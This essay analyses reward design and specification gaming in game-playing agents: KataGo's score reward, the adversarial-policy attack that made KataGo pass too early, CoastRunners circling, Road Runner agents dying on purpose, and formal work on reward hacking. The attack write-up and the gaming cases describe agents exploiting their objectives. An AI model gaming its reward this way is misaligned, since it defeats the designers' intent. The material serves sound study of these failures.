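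### KataGo: playing on with less search

David Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, his open-source Go program, which never resigns during self-play. If both sides have estimated the losing side's chance of winning at below 5% for five turns in a row, KataGo plays on but searches less. It also gives the resulting positions less weight in training, down to a tenth of the usual weight as the losing side's chances approach zero. According to KataGo's methods notes, this "soft resignation" avoids "pathological biases in the training data".

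In the example of the misjudged position, KataGo would play every game to the end and record wins at close to the true rate of 20%. The lower weight applies equally to wins and losses, so it slows learning without biasing the average. Weaker play after the cut-off could still change some results.

KataGo also needs finished games because its network learns to predict the final score and the final owner of every point on the board, and a resigned game has neither. Wu suggests that these predictions help the network learn what caused a loss. If it wrongly predicted that a group of stones was safe, the ownership data show which stones the opponent captured, which the result alone would not.

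Playing out a hopeless game with a reduced search takes more computation than resigning but less than playing on as normal. Early in training, KataGo examined 600 positions on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, an average of 225 per turn. If it examined only 100 on every turn once a game was hopeless, the remaining moves would take a little under half the usual computation.

Wu tested many of KataGo's techniques by removing them one at a time, but not soft resignation, so its benefit is uncertain. Wu did allow resignation at a 2% chance of winning in test matches against Leela Zero, another open-source program, since those games only had to produce a winner.

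### Why a winning program gives up points

A program that scores +1 for any win and −1 for any loss gains nothing from a larger margin. Suppose it must choose between a safe move that wins 99% of the time, usually by a point or two, and an ambitious move that wins 97% of the time, usually by twenty. It chooses the safe move, which has a value of 0.98 against 0.94 for the ambitious one. Strong human players often do the same when they are ahead.

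Sometimes the program gives up points without gaining any safety, much as AlphaZero gave away its queen in won games of self-capture chess.

AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by half a point in the first game of their May 2017 match. Silver and colleagues show a game AlphaGo Zero played against itself after 70 hours of training, which White won by half a point.

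White won both games because, with a komi of 7.5, normally only White can win by half a point. If every point on the board has an owner, Black's lead before komi is an odd number. A lead of 7 becomes a loss by half a point, and a lead of 9 becomes a win by 1.5.

AlphaGo does not play to increase its lead, so the final margin is poor evidence of how close the game was. Ke Jie may have been close to winning, or AlphaGo may have long estimated a high chance of winning and let its lead shrink.

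### Why a losing program plays strange moves

When a program is far behind, every move has almost the same low value, so small errors in its estimates can determine which one it plays. Suppose the program can threaten to capture some stones, but the opponent has one obvious reply that leaves the program two points worse off. If the search gives the opponent a 2% chance of missing that reply, the threat looks better than a solid move that wins 1% of the time. A competent opponent never misses it, so the program loses two points and may then try another threat.

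AlphaGo did something similar in the fourth game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Lee's move 78 turned the game in his favor, but AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning did not drop sharply until about move 87. It then played several moves that commentators considered plainly bad, and resigned at move 180.

The KataGo notes describe a related problem, the horizon effect, which has affected game programs since the early days of computer chess. A losing program plays useless or even harmful moves that delay the loss beyond the depth of its search. According to the notes, programs trained like AlphaZero learn to play such moves in self-play.

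Against a perfect opponent, every move in a lost position earns −1, so a perfect maximiser could play any of them. Against a person, it would look for complicated positions where the person was likely to make a mistake. Obvious threats are a poor way to cause mistakes, so against people the strange moves are mostly a failure of learning and search.

Handicap games are a particular problem because the weaker player starts with extra stones, so the program is far behind from the first move. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* (2019) explains that when every move seems almost certain to lose, AlphaZero-style programs without a second signal, such as the score, "lose any idea of how to play".

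### KataGo's reward for points

KataGo's search adds a reward for the score to the usual reward for winning. If x is the player's final lead in points, negative for a loss, the search tries to maximise the average of

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/B)

Sign(x) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and B is the length of the board, usually 19. x₀ is the average of the network's prediction of the final score, made at the start of each search. The constant c determines how much points matter. Wu lowered it from 0.5 to 0.3 during training and used 0.25 in the matches against Leela Zero.

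The table gives the score reward when c = 0.5 and B = 19.

| Points better than expected | Score reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 0.36 |
| 60 | 0.40 |

The first ten points add 0.15 to the reward, but going from 50 to 60 adds only 0.02. Wu designed it this way so that large, unlikely gains and losses would not influence the program's play too much. Suppose a move has a 10% chance of gaining 60 points and otherwise loses 5. It gains 1.5 points on average, so a reward proportional to points would favour it. Under KataGo's formula, its average score reward is −0.03, so the formula favours keeping the expected score.

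Centring the curve on the expected score keeps points valuable when one side is far ahead. If KataGo expects to lose by 40, saving five points adds 0.08. If the curve were centred on an even score, saving them would add only 0.017, and the program would again have little reason to prefer one move to another.

The score reward lies between −c and c. With c = 0.5, the score rewards of two outcomes can differ by at most 1, while a win is worth 2 more than a loss. A certain win is therefore better than a certain loss, whatever the margins. The game also stays zero-sum, because the opponent's score reward is the same number with the opposite sign.

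But the score reward is more than a tiebreak, because it can lead KataGo to risk losing for a larger win. Suppose KataGo expects to win by 10 points. It can guarantee a win by half a point, or play a move that usually wins by 10 but sometimes loses by 10. A program rewarded only for winning would always choose the certain win. With c = 0.5, the riskier move is better for KataGo as long as it loses less than about 6.5% of the time. With c = 0.25, the limit is about 3.5%.

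A strict tiebreak, which considers points only when two moves have exactly the same chance of winning, would avoid this trade. But it would rarely apply, because estimated chances are almost never exactly equal. In practice, the designer has to decide how much chance of winning to give up for an extra point.

### Effects on learning

Wu trained a version of KataGo without the score reward, and it learned more slowly, as measured by ratings that depended only on wins and losses. Rewarding points therefore helped the program learn to win, at least in the early stages.

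A likely reason is that points still distinguish good moves from bad ones after the winner is clear. Without the score reward, the search was spread over more moves, so the examples the network learned from were less clear. Wu had also hoped that the reward would stop the program from needlessly losing territory that did not affect the result, making the ownership data more consistent. The evidence for that was weaker.

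This shaping is not potential-based, so it can also change which move is best. These comparisons ran only until the program reached a strong amateur level. Wu warned that some of KataGo's techniques might need adjusting or removing in longer training runs.

Many earlier Go programmers had avoided rewarding points, because a single point can decide a game and a program that chases a larger lead may lose. Wu wrote that the score reward helped, contrary to the intuition from older tree-search programs. Sheppard (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a reply on a computer Go mailing list, objected that this account "glosses over important nuances". Sheppard thought much of Wu's paper showed that techniques which helped the older programs also help programs with neural networks.

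The score reward also let KataGo play reasonably in handicap games without any other special method, according to Wu's Jane Street blog post *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. *Updates and a New Run* adds that KataGo became popular online partly because of its handicap play, and that people also used its score and ownership estimates to analyse their own games.

### Is a half-point win a mistake?

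In a tournament, a half-point win counts as much as any other, so AlphaGo's reward matched the rules. By that standard, giving up points to make a win safer is good play, and giving them up for no benefit is harmless. An agent that maximised this reward perfectly could do either, so neither is a learning failure, and in a match neither defeats the purpose of the reward.

But people also use Go programs to study the game, and a player who copies a careless winning move may learn a bad habit. Wu says that people often want to see the sharpest play even after the program evaluates the game as decided. In that case, the fault lies in using the tournament objective for teaching, since it rewards only the result and not the remaining points.

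The only aim in Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, is to find the best score each side can force. Many people consider it the hardest Go problem. Jane Street trained KataGo on it for a week, with about 70% of the training games starting from positions in the problem. For each starting position, Wu set komi close to KataGo's current estimate of the fair value. If KataGo predicted that Black would finish three points ahead, for example, a komi of about three made the game even, so one extra point could decide the winner.

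Adjusting komi this way means a player must score precisely to win, even without a separate reward for points. In the best line people had found, Black won by three points. After training, KataGo suggested three new moves and estimated that White would win by two points, or at least by one.

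## Go: ending the game by passing

A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and play stops when both players pass in a row. KataGo never resigns in training, so it has to learn when passing is safe. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent that a human amateur could easily beat, but that got KataGo to pass too early in almost every game. Whether KataGo lost those games depends on which scoring rules are used.

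### Dead stones

A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. A group is called dead if its owner cannot prevent this. Good players recognise dead groups long before they are captured, so they rarely play out the capture. After two passes, the players agree which stones are dead, take them off the board and count. If they disagree, they play on until the answer is clear or ask a referee. The Online Go Server includes a removal phase like this in every ruleset listed in its *go rules comparison matrix*.

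Programs need a scoring method that does not depend on the players agreeing. Many use the rules that John Tromp and Bill Taylor set out in *The game of Go*. Under Tromp–Taylor rules, the game ends after two consecutive passes and the board is scored as it stands. Each player gets one point for every stone of their colour and one for every empty intersection that connects, through adjacent empty intersections, only to stones of that colour.

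Every stone still on the board therefore counts as alive. A single dead stone can stop all the territory around it from counting, because the empty points there connect to both colours. The owner of the territory has to capture the stone before the game ends. This takes time but loses no points, since a stone placed in one's own territory is worth as much as the empty point it fills. Under Japanese rules, which count surrounded points but not stones, each unnecessary move of this kind would lose a point.

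Tromp and Taylor also offer an optional shortcut for human players. After two passes, the players may agree on which stones to remove. The game ends with the board as it stands only after four passes in a row.

### One board, two winners

In this position on a five-by-five board, B is a black stone, W a white stone and a dot an empty point. It is White's turn, and there is no komi.

```
    a b c d e
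5   . B W . B
4   . B W . .
3   . B W W W
2   . B W . .
1   . B W B .
```

White's stones wall off two corners of four points each, with one black stone in each corner, at d1 and e5. Black cannot build a living group in so small a space, and White's wall is safe whoever moves first. Two people would agree that those two black stones are dead. White then has seven stones and eight points of territory, while Black has five other stones and the five points of column a. White wins 15–10.

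If White passes, then Black passes, and a program applies Tromp–Taylor rules, Black wins 12–7. Black has seven stones and five points of territory, while White has only seven stones. The six empty points in the two corners count for neither player because they connect to both colours.

KataGo's self-play uses a slightly different scoring rule. Before counting the board, it removes enemy stones from any "pass-alive" territory, which roughly means territory whose surrounding stones can't be captured even if their owner passes every turn. According to KataGo's published rules, this option is meant to speed up self-play and makes no practical difference to correct play.

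White's wall fails the test because Black could capture it with five moves in a row, at d2, e2, d5, d4 and e4. No sensible opponent would allow this, but the definition doesn't take that into account. KataGo's version therefore leaves the two black stones where they are and also gives Black the win.

Two more white stones, at e2 and e4, would make the wall pass-alive. KataGo's version would then remove both black stones, and White would win. The table assumes that Black passes on every turn.

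| What White does before the game ends | People agree on dead stones | Tromp–Taylor | KataGo's self-play version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes at once | White 15–10 | Black 12–7 | Black 12–7 |
| Plays at e2 and e4, then passes | White 15–10 | Black 12–9 | White 15–10 |
| Captures both black stones, then passes | White 15–10 | White 15–10 | White 15–10 |

Under any of these rules, White can win 15–10 by capturing the stones before passing. The rules disagree only if White stops early.

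### An opponent that wins by passing

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an "adversary" program to beat one fixed opponent, KataGo. The adversary's network started from random values and learned only from games against KataGo. It first faced a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and moved on to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games. The adversary used KataGo's own network to predict replies when searching for a move.

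KataGo played these games without search, choosing moves directly from its network. Wang and colleagues estimate that it was still about as strong as a top-100 European player.

The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Its training took 20.4 days on a single V100 graphics processor, compared with at least 15,881 days for KataGo, so it used at most about 0.13% as much computation. It trained on about 92,000 games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

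The adversary was still not good at Go, and one of the researchers, a novice, beat it overwhelmingly. FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, describes the adversary's strategy in *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary takes a small territory in one corner and scatters weak stones across the rest of the board. KataGo surrounds those stones but passes before capturing enough of them. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. It scores points for its corner, which has no KataGo stones in it. As in the five-by-five example, KataGo's much larger area counts for neither player because the adversary's stones are still there.

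Wang and colleagues looked closely at 250 of the games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them and won the other three without passing. After its last move, its network's estimate of its chance of winning was always above 99.5%. The predicted winning margin averaged 134.5 points, when KataGo was one move from losing by about 86.

KataGo's extra reward for points could not have helped much here, because capturing a stone gains nothing if the network already counts it as dead.

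Exploiting the weakness took little skill. Wang and colleagues also tried simple programs that placed stones by a fixed rule and passed whenever that would win immediately. One that played random moves around the edge won 45% of its games as White against KataGo playing without search, usually because of komi. An earlier KataGo network lost every game to this program and to another that played at random anywhere on the board.

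### What a little search changes

The trick worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. The adversary's win rate fell from 100% without search to 15.3% when KataGo examined eight positions per move, partly because the adversary still modeled KataGo as not searching. With an accurate model of KataGo's search, the adversary won 87.8% of games at eight positions per move, 8% at 16, and none at 32 or more.

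Search helps because it can reach the end of the game. If KataGo's search tries a pass and then a pass in reply, that line of play ends the game, and the program scores the board instead of relying on its network's estimate. Searching a few positions can be enough, provided the search tries the opponent's pass.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a 2022 version of the work, claimed that the attack won more than 50% of games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be nearly superhuman. The lower figures come from the version published in 2023.

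Thirty-two positions is a very small search. A commenter in a 2022 Reddit thread started by xutw21 measured about 200 positions per second on an inexpensive graphics card. Wu wrote in the same thread that KataGo's self-play then used 1,500 positions per move and that serious matches often used millions.

### Forbidding the pass

Wang and colleagues also tested a repair that needs no search. It forbids KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory, which is territory the opponent cannot take whatever it plays. The repair also stops KataGo from filling in that territory, because doing so could eventually lose it.

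The adversary lost all 1,600 games against the repaired program, which confirms that it had been winning only through the early passes.

The repair made KataGo slightly weaker. The repaired version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither version searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both examined 2,048 positions per move. This is a loss of roughly 30 Elo points, which is too large to attribute to chance.

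One reason may be that a player sometimes needs to pass. In a position called seki, two opposing groups share their last empty points, and whoever plays there first loses stones. Wang and colleagues show a game that KataGo, playing Black, wins by 8.5 points if it passes. The repaired version has to play in the seki instead and loses by 25.5 points. A separate adversary learned to set up such positions.

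The repair is also unpleasant for human opponents, since KataGo has to keep playing after the result is obvious. It left another weakness in place. A new adversary, trained against the repaired program, learned to capture large ring-shaped groups and won 95.7% of its games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

### Had KataGo really lost?

Many Go players thought the research relied on a scoring trick. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a discussion on the Online Go Server's forum, one player wrote that the researchers "just beat the server, or the ruleset". A self-described 6 dan commenter in xutw21's thread had never heard of the rules used and called the research an insult to the Go community.

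The critics were right that KataGo would have won the published games under the rules people normally use. FAR AI concedes that KataGo's confidence was "in a way" justified, because KataGo could easily have captured most of the scattered stones.

Some critics also said, wrongly, that KataGo was not built for Tromp–Taylor rules or had no information that it was playing under them. KataGo trains on many combinations of rules, and its network receives the current combination as an input. The release notes *Various bugfixes for search and training* describe a change that makes the search better account for whether the rules require players to capture dead stones before the game ends. KataGo's developers clearly meant it to handle both kinds of ending. The program has an optional setting that makes it pass sooner, as a courtesy to human opponents, but Wang and colleagues turned it off.

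Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who later joined the research team, raised a more careful objection. According to the original description of KataGo, self-play did not require players to capture stones within pass-alive territory. Pelrine argued that the adversary exploited this exemption, since KataGo had trained under a rule that removed dead stones but the researchers had tested it under one that did not.

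Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, replied that they had used KataGo's own scoring, with the same exception for pass-alive territory. The exception did not help KataGo because its territory was not pass-alive. Its walls were safe in any normal game, but an opponent with unlimited free moves could have captured them, as in the five-by-five example. Pelrine had taken "pass-alive" to mean roughly what players mean by alive, but after working through the definition agreed that there was "something more than just an exploit against the rules going on".

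Gleave was right that the test used a rule from KataGo's training, but overstated the case by writing that KataGo had trained primarily with these rules. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues report an estimate from KataGo's author that this exact ruleset made up only a few percent of the training data. The figure is 10% or perhaps 20% if it includes rulesets that differ only in ways that should not affect the attack.

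Some of the other training games used territory scoring, as in Japanese rules. In KataGo's version of territory scoring, two passes lead to two clean-up phases instead of ending the game. Each move in the second phase earns a point of compensation, so players can capture dead stones without losing territory. White could safely pass in the five-by-five position under those rules, so KataGo's network had to learn that the same pass loses the game only under some rules.

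The critics have a point, though a narrower one than most of them made. KataGo's training did include the rule it lost under, but it also included many games in which passing early was fine. Nobody has shown that this caused the mistake. Wang and colleagues suspect that the adversary's positions were too different from those in self-play. A commenter in xutw21's thread suggested that such positions might be rare because KataGo searches during self-play, so it would refute the trick whenever a copy of itself tried it, and neither side would learn to play that way.

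Wu had seen similar gaps elsewhere. Wu wrote that KataGo can handle a notoriously complicated opening called the flying dagger only because someone added variations of it to the training by hand. Wu thought the research was good overall but objected to calling KataGo nearly superhuman at 64 positions per move, because that estimate came from ordinary games and the games in the research were nothing like those. Another related complaint was that nobody uses KataGo without search. Gleave replied that some programs play without it online and regularly beat strong players.

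People also disagreed about which rules were normal. Gleave called Tromp–Taylor the standard for evaluation in computer Go. Another commenter said that programmers used it only occasionally, for convenience, and that Chinese and Japanese rules were far more common. Wu had used Tromp–Taylor rules to test KataGo against other programs, so they were a reasonable choice for an experiment between programs, but they are a poor guide to what a human opponent would accept.

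KataGo's early pass was a learning failure when judged by the reward under the rules in force. A perfect maximiser of that reward would have captured the stones first, and KataGo avoided the trap when given a small amount of search. The adversary earned its reward, but not quite in the way its trainers wanted. FAR AI says the team introduced the repair partly to keep later adversaries from getting stuck on the passing trick.

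Tromp and Taylor's rules determine the result of any finished game without anyone's judgment, and the rules people use also determine it, through agreement, further play or a referee. The dispute was over which set of rules decides what counts as beating KataGo at Go.

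## Points for progress: the boat race and Road Runner

Go players count the score once, at the end, but most video games award points throughout. This becomes a problem when an agent can collect the same points over and over.

### A race that rewards hitting targets

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced.

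The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

That figure compares points, not finishing times. OpenAI does not say how many people played, or whether they were trying to score points or win the race. More usefully, OpenAI also reports that the agent scored more than a player can by completing the course normally. A perfect maximiser would score at least as much as the agent, so it would not race normally either, which makes the circling specification gaming.

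It is hard to make a single reward outweigh a repeatable one. Suppose a lap of the lagoon takes 100 steps and earns 30 points, while the finish is 1,000 steps away, ends the race and earns a reward F. (We ignore any targets on the way.) With no discounting and no time limit, circling earns unlimited points, so no finite value of F makes finishing the better choice.

With a limit of 5,000 steps, circling throughout earns 1,500 points. Circling for 4,000 steps and then finishing earns 1,200 points plus the finishing reward, F, which is better if F is more than 300. But going straight to the finish earns only F, so even a very large F would not make the boat go straight there.

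Discounting limits the value of circling forever to 30γ^100/(1 − γ^100), but it also reduces the value of the finish to γ^1000 · F.

| Discount factor | Value of circling forever | F needed to make the boat head for the finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 285 | about 775 |
| 0.99 | 17 | about 400,000 |

The lower discount factor makes circling less valuable, but it reduces the value of the distant finish far more.

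Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best behaviour. But in OpenAI's account, the game's score seems to have been the only reward. If so, the agent had no separate reward for finishing, and removing the points would have left it with no reward to learn from.

OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate people, since nearly all of them would try to finish the course. It also suggested having people rate the agent's play, and even a little feedback might have been enough. Its third suggestion was to train the agent on many similar games so that it could infer that races are meant to be finished. But the agent might also infer from those games that driving off the road hardly matters, and then leave the road where doing so is dangerous.

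### Losing a life to replay a level

In Road Runner, an Atari game based on the cartoon, the player runs from the Coyote and scores by eating birdseed and knocking the Coyote out. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, describe agents that learn to get themselves killed at a precise moment on level 1. They then repeat part of that level, where they score more than they would on level 2, which takes a long time to master. (Saunders and colleagues credit an earlier paper, from 2016, with the discovery.)

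The game deducts no points for losing a life. A lost life matters only because the player could have used it to score later. Suppose an agent nearing the end of level 1 has three lives, and replaying part of the level earns 2,000 points. The table compares going straight on with deliberately losing two lives first.

| Agent | Points per life from level 2 onwards | Goes straight on | Loses two lives first |
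|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 500 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Skilled | 10,000 | 30,000 | 14,000 |

Dying is the better choice for a beginner agent, but it keeps it from practising level 2. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum that would never trap a human player. In terms of total score, it is a learning failure, because an agent that mastered level 2 would score more.

Discounting makes the classification less certain. The Road Runner agent of Saunders and colleagues had a discount factor of 0.99, so points that a spare life would earn 1,000 or more steps later counted for less than 0.005% of their full value. Even an agent that perfectly maximised the discounted reward might therefore give up the life if replaying level 1 earned points sooner than starting level 2.

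The rule for ending an episode also matters. For Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues ended the training episode whenever the agent lost a life. Under that rule, an agent would have no reason to die for a replay, because points scored after the death would not count towards that episode.

They also tried penalising deaths on level 1 by more than the agent could earn in a whole episode. This removed any incentive to die, so when the agent still occasionally got stuck in behaviour that killed it quickly, the cause must have been a failure of learning.

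### When every second costs points

As mentioned earlier, a cost for every step makes a quick loss better than a slow one.

ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* describes a widely shared example, a simulated chase between wolves and sheep. A wolf received +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for running into a boulder and −0.1 for each second. Hitting a boulder killed the wolf. After 20,000 training iterations, the wolves had become worse at catching sheep and were running into boulders instead.

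If a wolf reaches a boulder in two seconds, its total reward is −1.2. A chase that fails after 60 seconds gives −6. If a successful chase takes 30 seconds, it gives 10 − 3 = 7. A wolf that succeeds with probability p should therefore chase the sheep only if

7p − 6(1 − p) > −1.2

which means that p must be above about 37%. A wolf that succeeds 20% of the time averages −3.4 by chasing, so it does better by hitting the boulder. But a wolf that is sure to succeed should chase even if it takes nearly two minutes. (The chase times are invented, but the rewards are the reported ones.)

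The behaviour was therefore probably a learning failure. One of the game's designers, known as Sdust, also blamed too little training and said the wolf eventually learned to catch sheep.

The evidence for this story is thin. ChinAI, a newsletter by Jeff Ding, translated an article from the Chinese outlet AI Era and cites a video by Sdust. It cites no paper or published training results. The rewards make the behaviour plausible, but the only evidence for the wolf's later recovery is the designer's account.

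*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, warns that bonuses given at every step can have the opposite effect, encouraging an agent to delay the end of an episode. A bonus that the agent can collect only once avoids this, but it can still change which behaviour earns the most reward. For example, a one-time bonus of 5 points makes it worthwhile to take a detour that loses 3.

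### Bonuses that cancel out

The potential-based bonuses described at the start avoid this problem. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from position s to s′ leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

To see why, let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in position s and plays as well as possible afterwards. With the bonuses, this becomes

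Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − φ(s)

The bonuses change the value of every action in a given position by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. A similar equation holds for agents that play imperfectly, so nearly optimal behaviour also remains nearly optimal.

In a lecture on the theorem, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle on a row of four positions. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, and moving from the last position to the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. The table compares this bonus with one based on potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with no discounting.

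| Move | Original reward | Simple bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One position back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Both moves together | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With the simple bonus, the bicycle gains a point each time it moves forward and back, so doing that forever earns more than reaching the goal. With the potential-based bonus, it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way forward. When γ = 1, the bonuses cancel on a loop of any length, because they add the potential of each position once and subtract it once.

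The example has a real precedent from 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported rewarding a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

With discounting, the bonuses around a loop do not cancel exactly. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculate that the bonuses around a loop of L steps, starting and ending at s, add up to (γ^L − 1)φ(s). If φ(s) is negative, this is a small positive reward. But the agent gains nothing overall, because the loop delays its later bonuses, reducing their value by the same amount.

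A designer could use this method in the boat race by rewarding the boat for finishing and setting the potential to the share of the course completed. Circling the lagoon would then give the boat no advantage over heading for the finish.

Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any other kind of bonus can change the best behaviour unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular game, and Pommerman agents trained with rewards for kills and pick-ups did learn to play better.

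### What the last position must be worth

The guarantee depends on how an episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the total reward for an episode of N steps as

total with bonuses = original total + γ^N φ(s_N) − φ(s_0)

The agent can influence where and when the episode ends, so a nonzero potential at the final position s_N may give it a reason to end the episode in the wrong place.

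In Grześ's example, an agent can end the episode in one of two places. The first earns no reward but has a potential of 1,000. The second earns a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent starts from a position with a potential of 0, so reaching the first place in one step is worth 1,000γ and reaching the second is worth 100 + 10γ. The agent prefers the first whenever γ is above about 0.10.

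The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally removes the potential added by the step before, but no step follows the last one to remove what it added. Omitting the final bonus is not enough, because the positions just before the end may have different potentials.

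Klassen's bicycle example breaks this rule by giving the goal a potential of 9. This is harmless because there is only one place to finish and no discounting, so every completed episode gets the same extra 9 points.

Grześ also applies the rule to time limits, whereas Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential when time runs out. If the time limit ends the task, Grześ is right that the potential should be zero. Keeping the ordinary potential can be right if the limit only interrupts training and the algorithm adds an estimate of future reward, as in the truncated race described earlier, because that estimate cancels the potential.

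### Why a safe bonus can still slow learning

The theorem establishes which behaviour is best, but not whether an agent will learn it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this in 160 training runs on small grids, with agents that could see only the area around them. In one task, the agent had to reach the goal through a single gap in a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward from the task.

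They compared two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest safe path. Agents with the shortest-path potential learned faster than agents without a bonus. The straight-line potential had no clear effect on learning speed, but it more than doubled the number of deaths early in training.

The rule about final positions helps explain those deaths. The potentials were negative everywhere except at the end, where they had to be zero. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best safe step earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the bonuses added up to the same total whether the agent died or reached the goal, so dying was never the best choice. But until the agent found the goal, it had little to learn from except these bonuses.

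Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus that rewarded progress without penalizing retreat. They calculated that moving back and forth between two cells could earn about 2.0 after discounting, roughly as much as reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

The shortest-path potential was not always reliable either. In a task with a wall instead of lava, some agents that could see only a five-by-five area got stuck in loops and never learned. The potential gave them a tiny bonus for standing still, but agents kept getting stuck even after the researchers changed it to penalize standing still.

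*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) traces extensions of the theorem to potentials that change over time, to episodes of limited length and to bonuses for exploring. It also mentions a method for turning other kinds of bonuses into potential-based ones, but a later paper showed that this method can still change the best behaviour. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods that adjust rewards during training. How quickly these methods can adjust rewards without making learning unstable remains an open question.

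### When a substitute reward can never mislead

Designers often have to train on a proxy, a substitute for what they want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when this is completely safe. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks one policy (a complete way of behaving) above another while the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

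One of their examples is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The table shows the value of cleaning each room, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Policies that they rank differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic only; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom; kitchen only |

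The first proxy ignores the kitchen, but this is safe because the kitchen is never worth more than one of the other rooms.

This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and nothing else. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. The first proxy gives them 0.5 and 0.4, so it ranks the first policy higher. The true reward gives them 0.5 and 1.4, which reverses the ranking, so the proxy is now hackable.

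Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. This holds even among policies that do well on the proxy. But if the agent has a fixed, finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward.

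Potential-based bonuses pass this strict test because they change every policy's total reward by the same amount. Changing the value of a draw fails the test because it can change which policy scores higher. Football scoring favours the gamble described at the start, with its 20% chance of winning and 30% chance of losing, while chess scoring favours the draw, so each scheme is a hackable proxy for the other.

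A hackable proxy does not always cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, however small or unlikely to matter. It also counts cases where the proxy undervalues good behaviour. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it does little harm if its reward gives no credit for doing so. They cite an earlier study that trained agents on deliberately imperfect rewards and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

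*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition of reward hacking, based on a reference policy such as ordinary human behaviour. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for a repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy.

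The boat race probably meets this definition too. If human players who hit more targets also tend to get further round the course, their score is a reasonable proxy for racing well. The agent beat the average human score by 20%, but it raced worse than a typical player who finishes the course.

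## Placements and tiebreaks: Mahjong, Diplomacy and football

In CoastRunners, the points had little to do with who won the race. Points can mislead an agent even when they do decide the winner, because many competitions convert them at the end into a result, such as a finishing position or a place in the next round. An extra point is then valuable only if it improves that result. Sometimes it has no effect, and occasionally it makes the result worse.

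### Mahjong: when to let somebody else win

Japanese Mahjong has four players, who each start with 25,000 points. In each round they take turns drawing and discarding tiles until somebody completes a winning hand or the tiles run out. If the winner drew the tile that completed the hand, the other three all lose points to the winner. If an opponent discarded that tile, that opponent alone loses the whole amount. A player who is trying to win the round often has to discard tiles that might complete someone else's hand, while a player who has given up on winning can usually pick safe ones.

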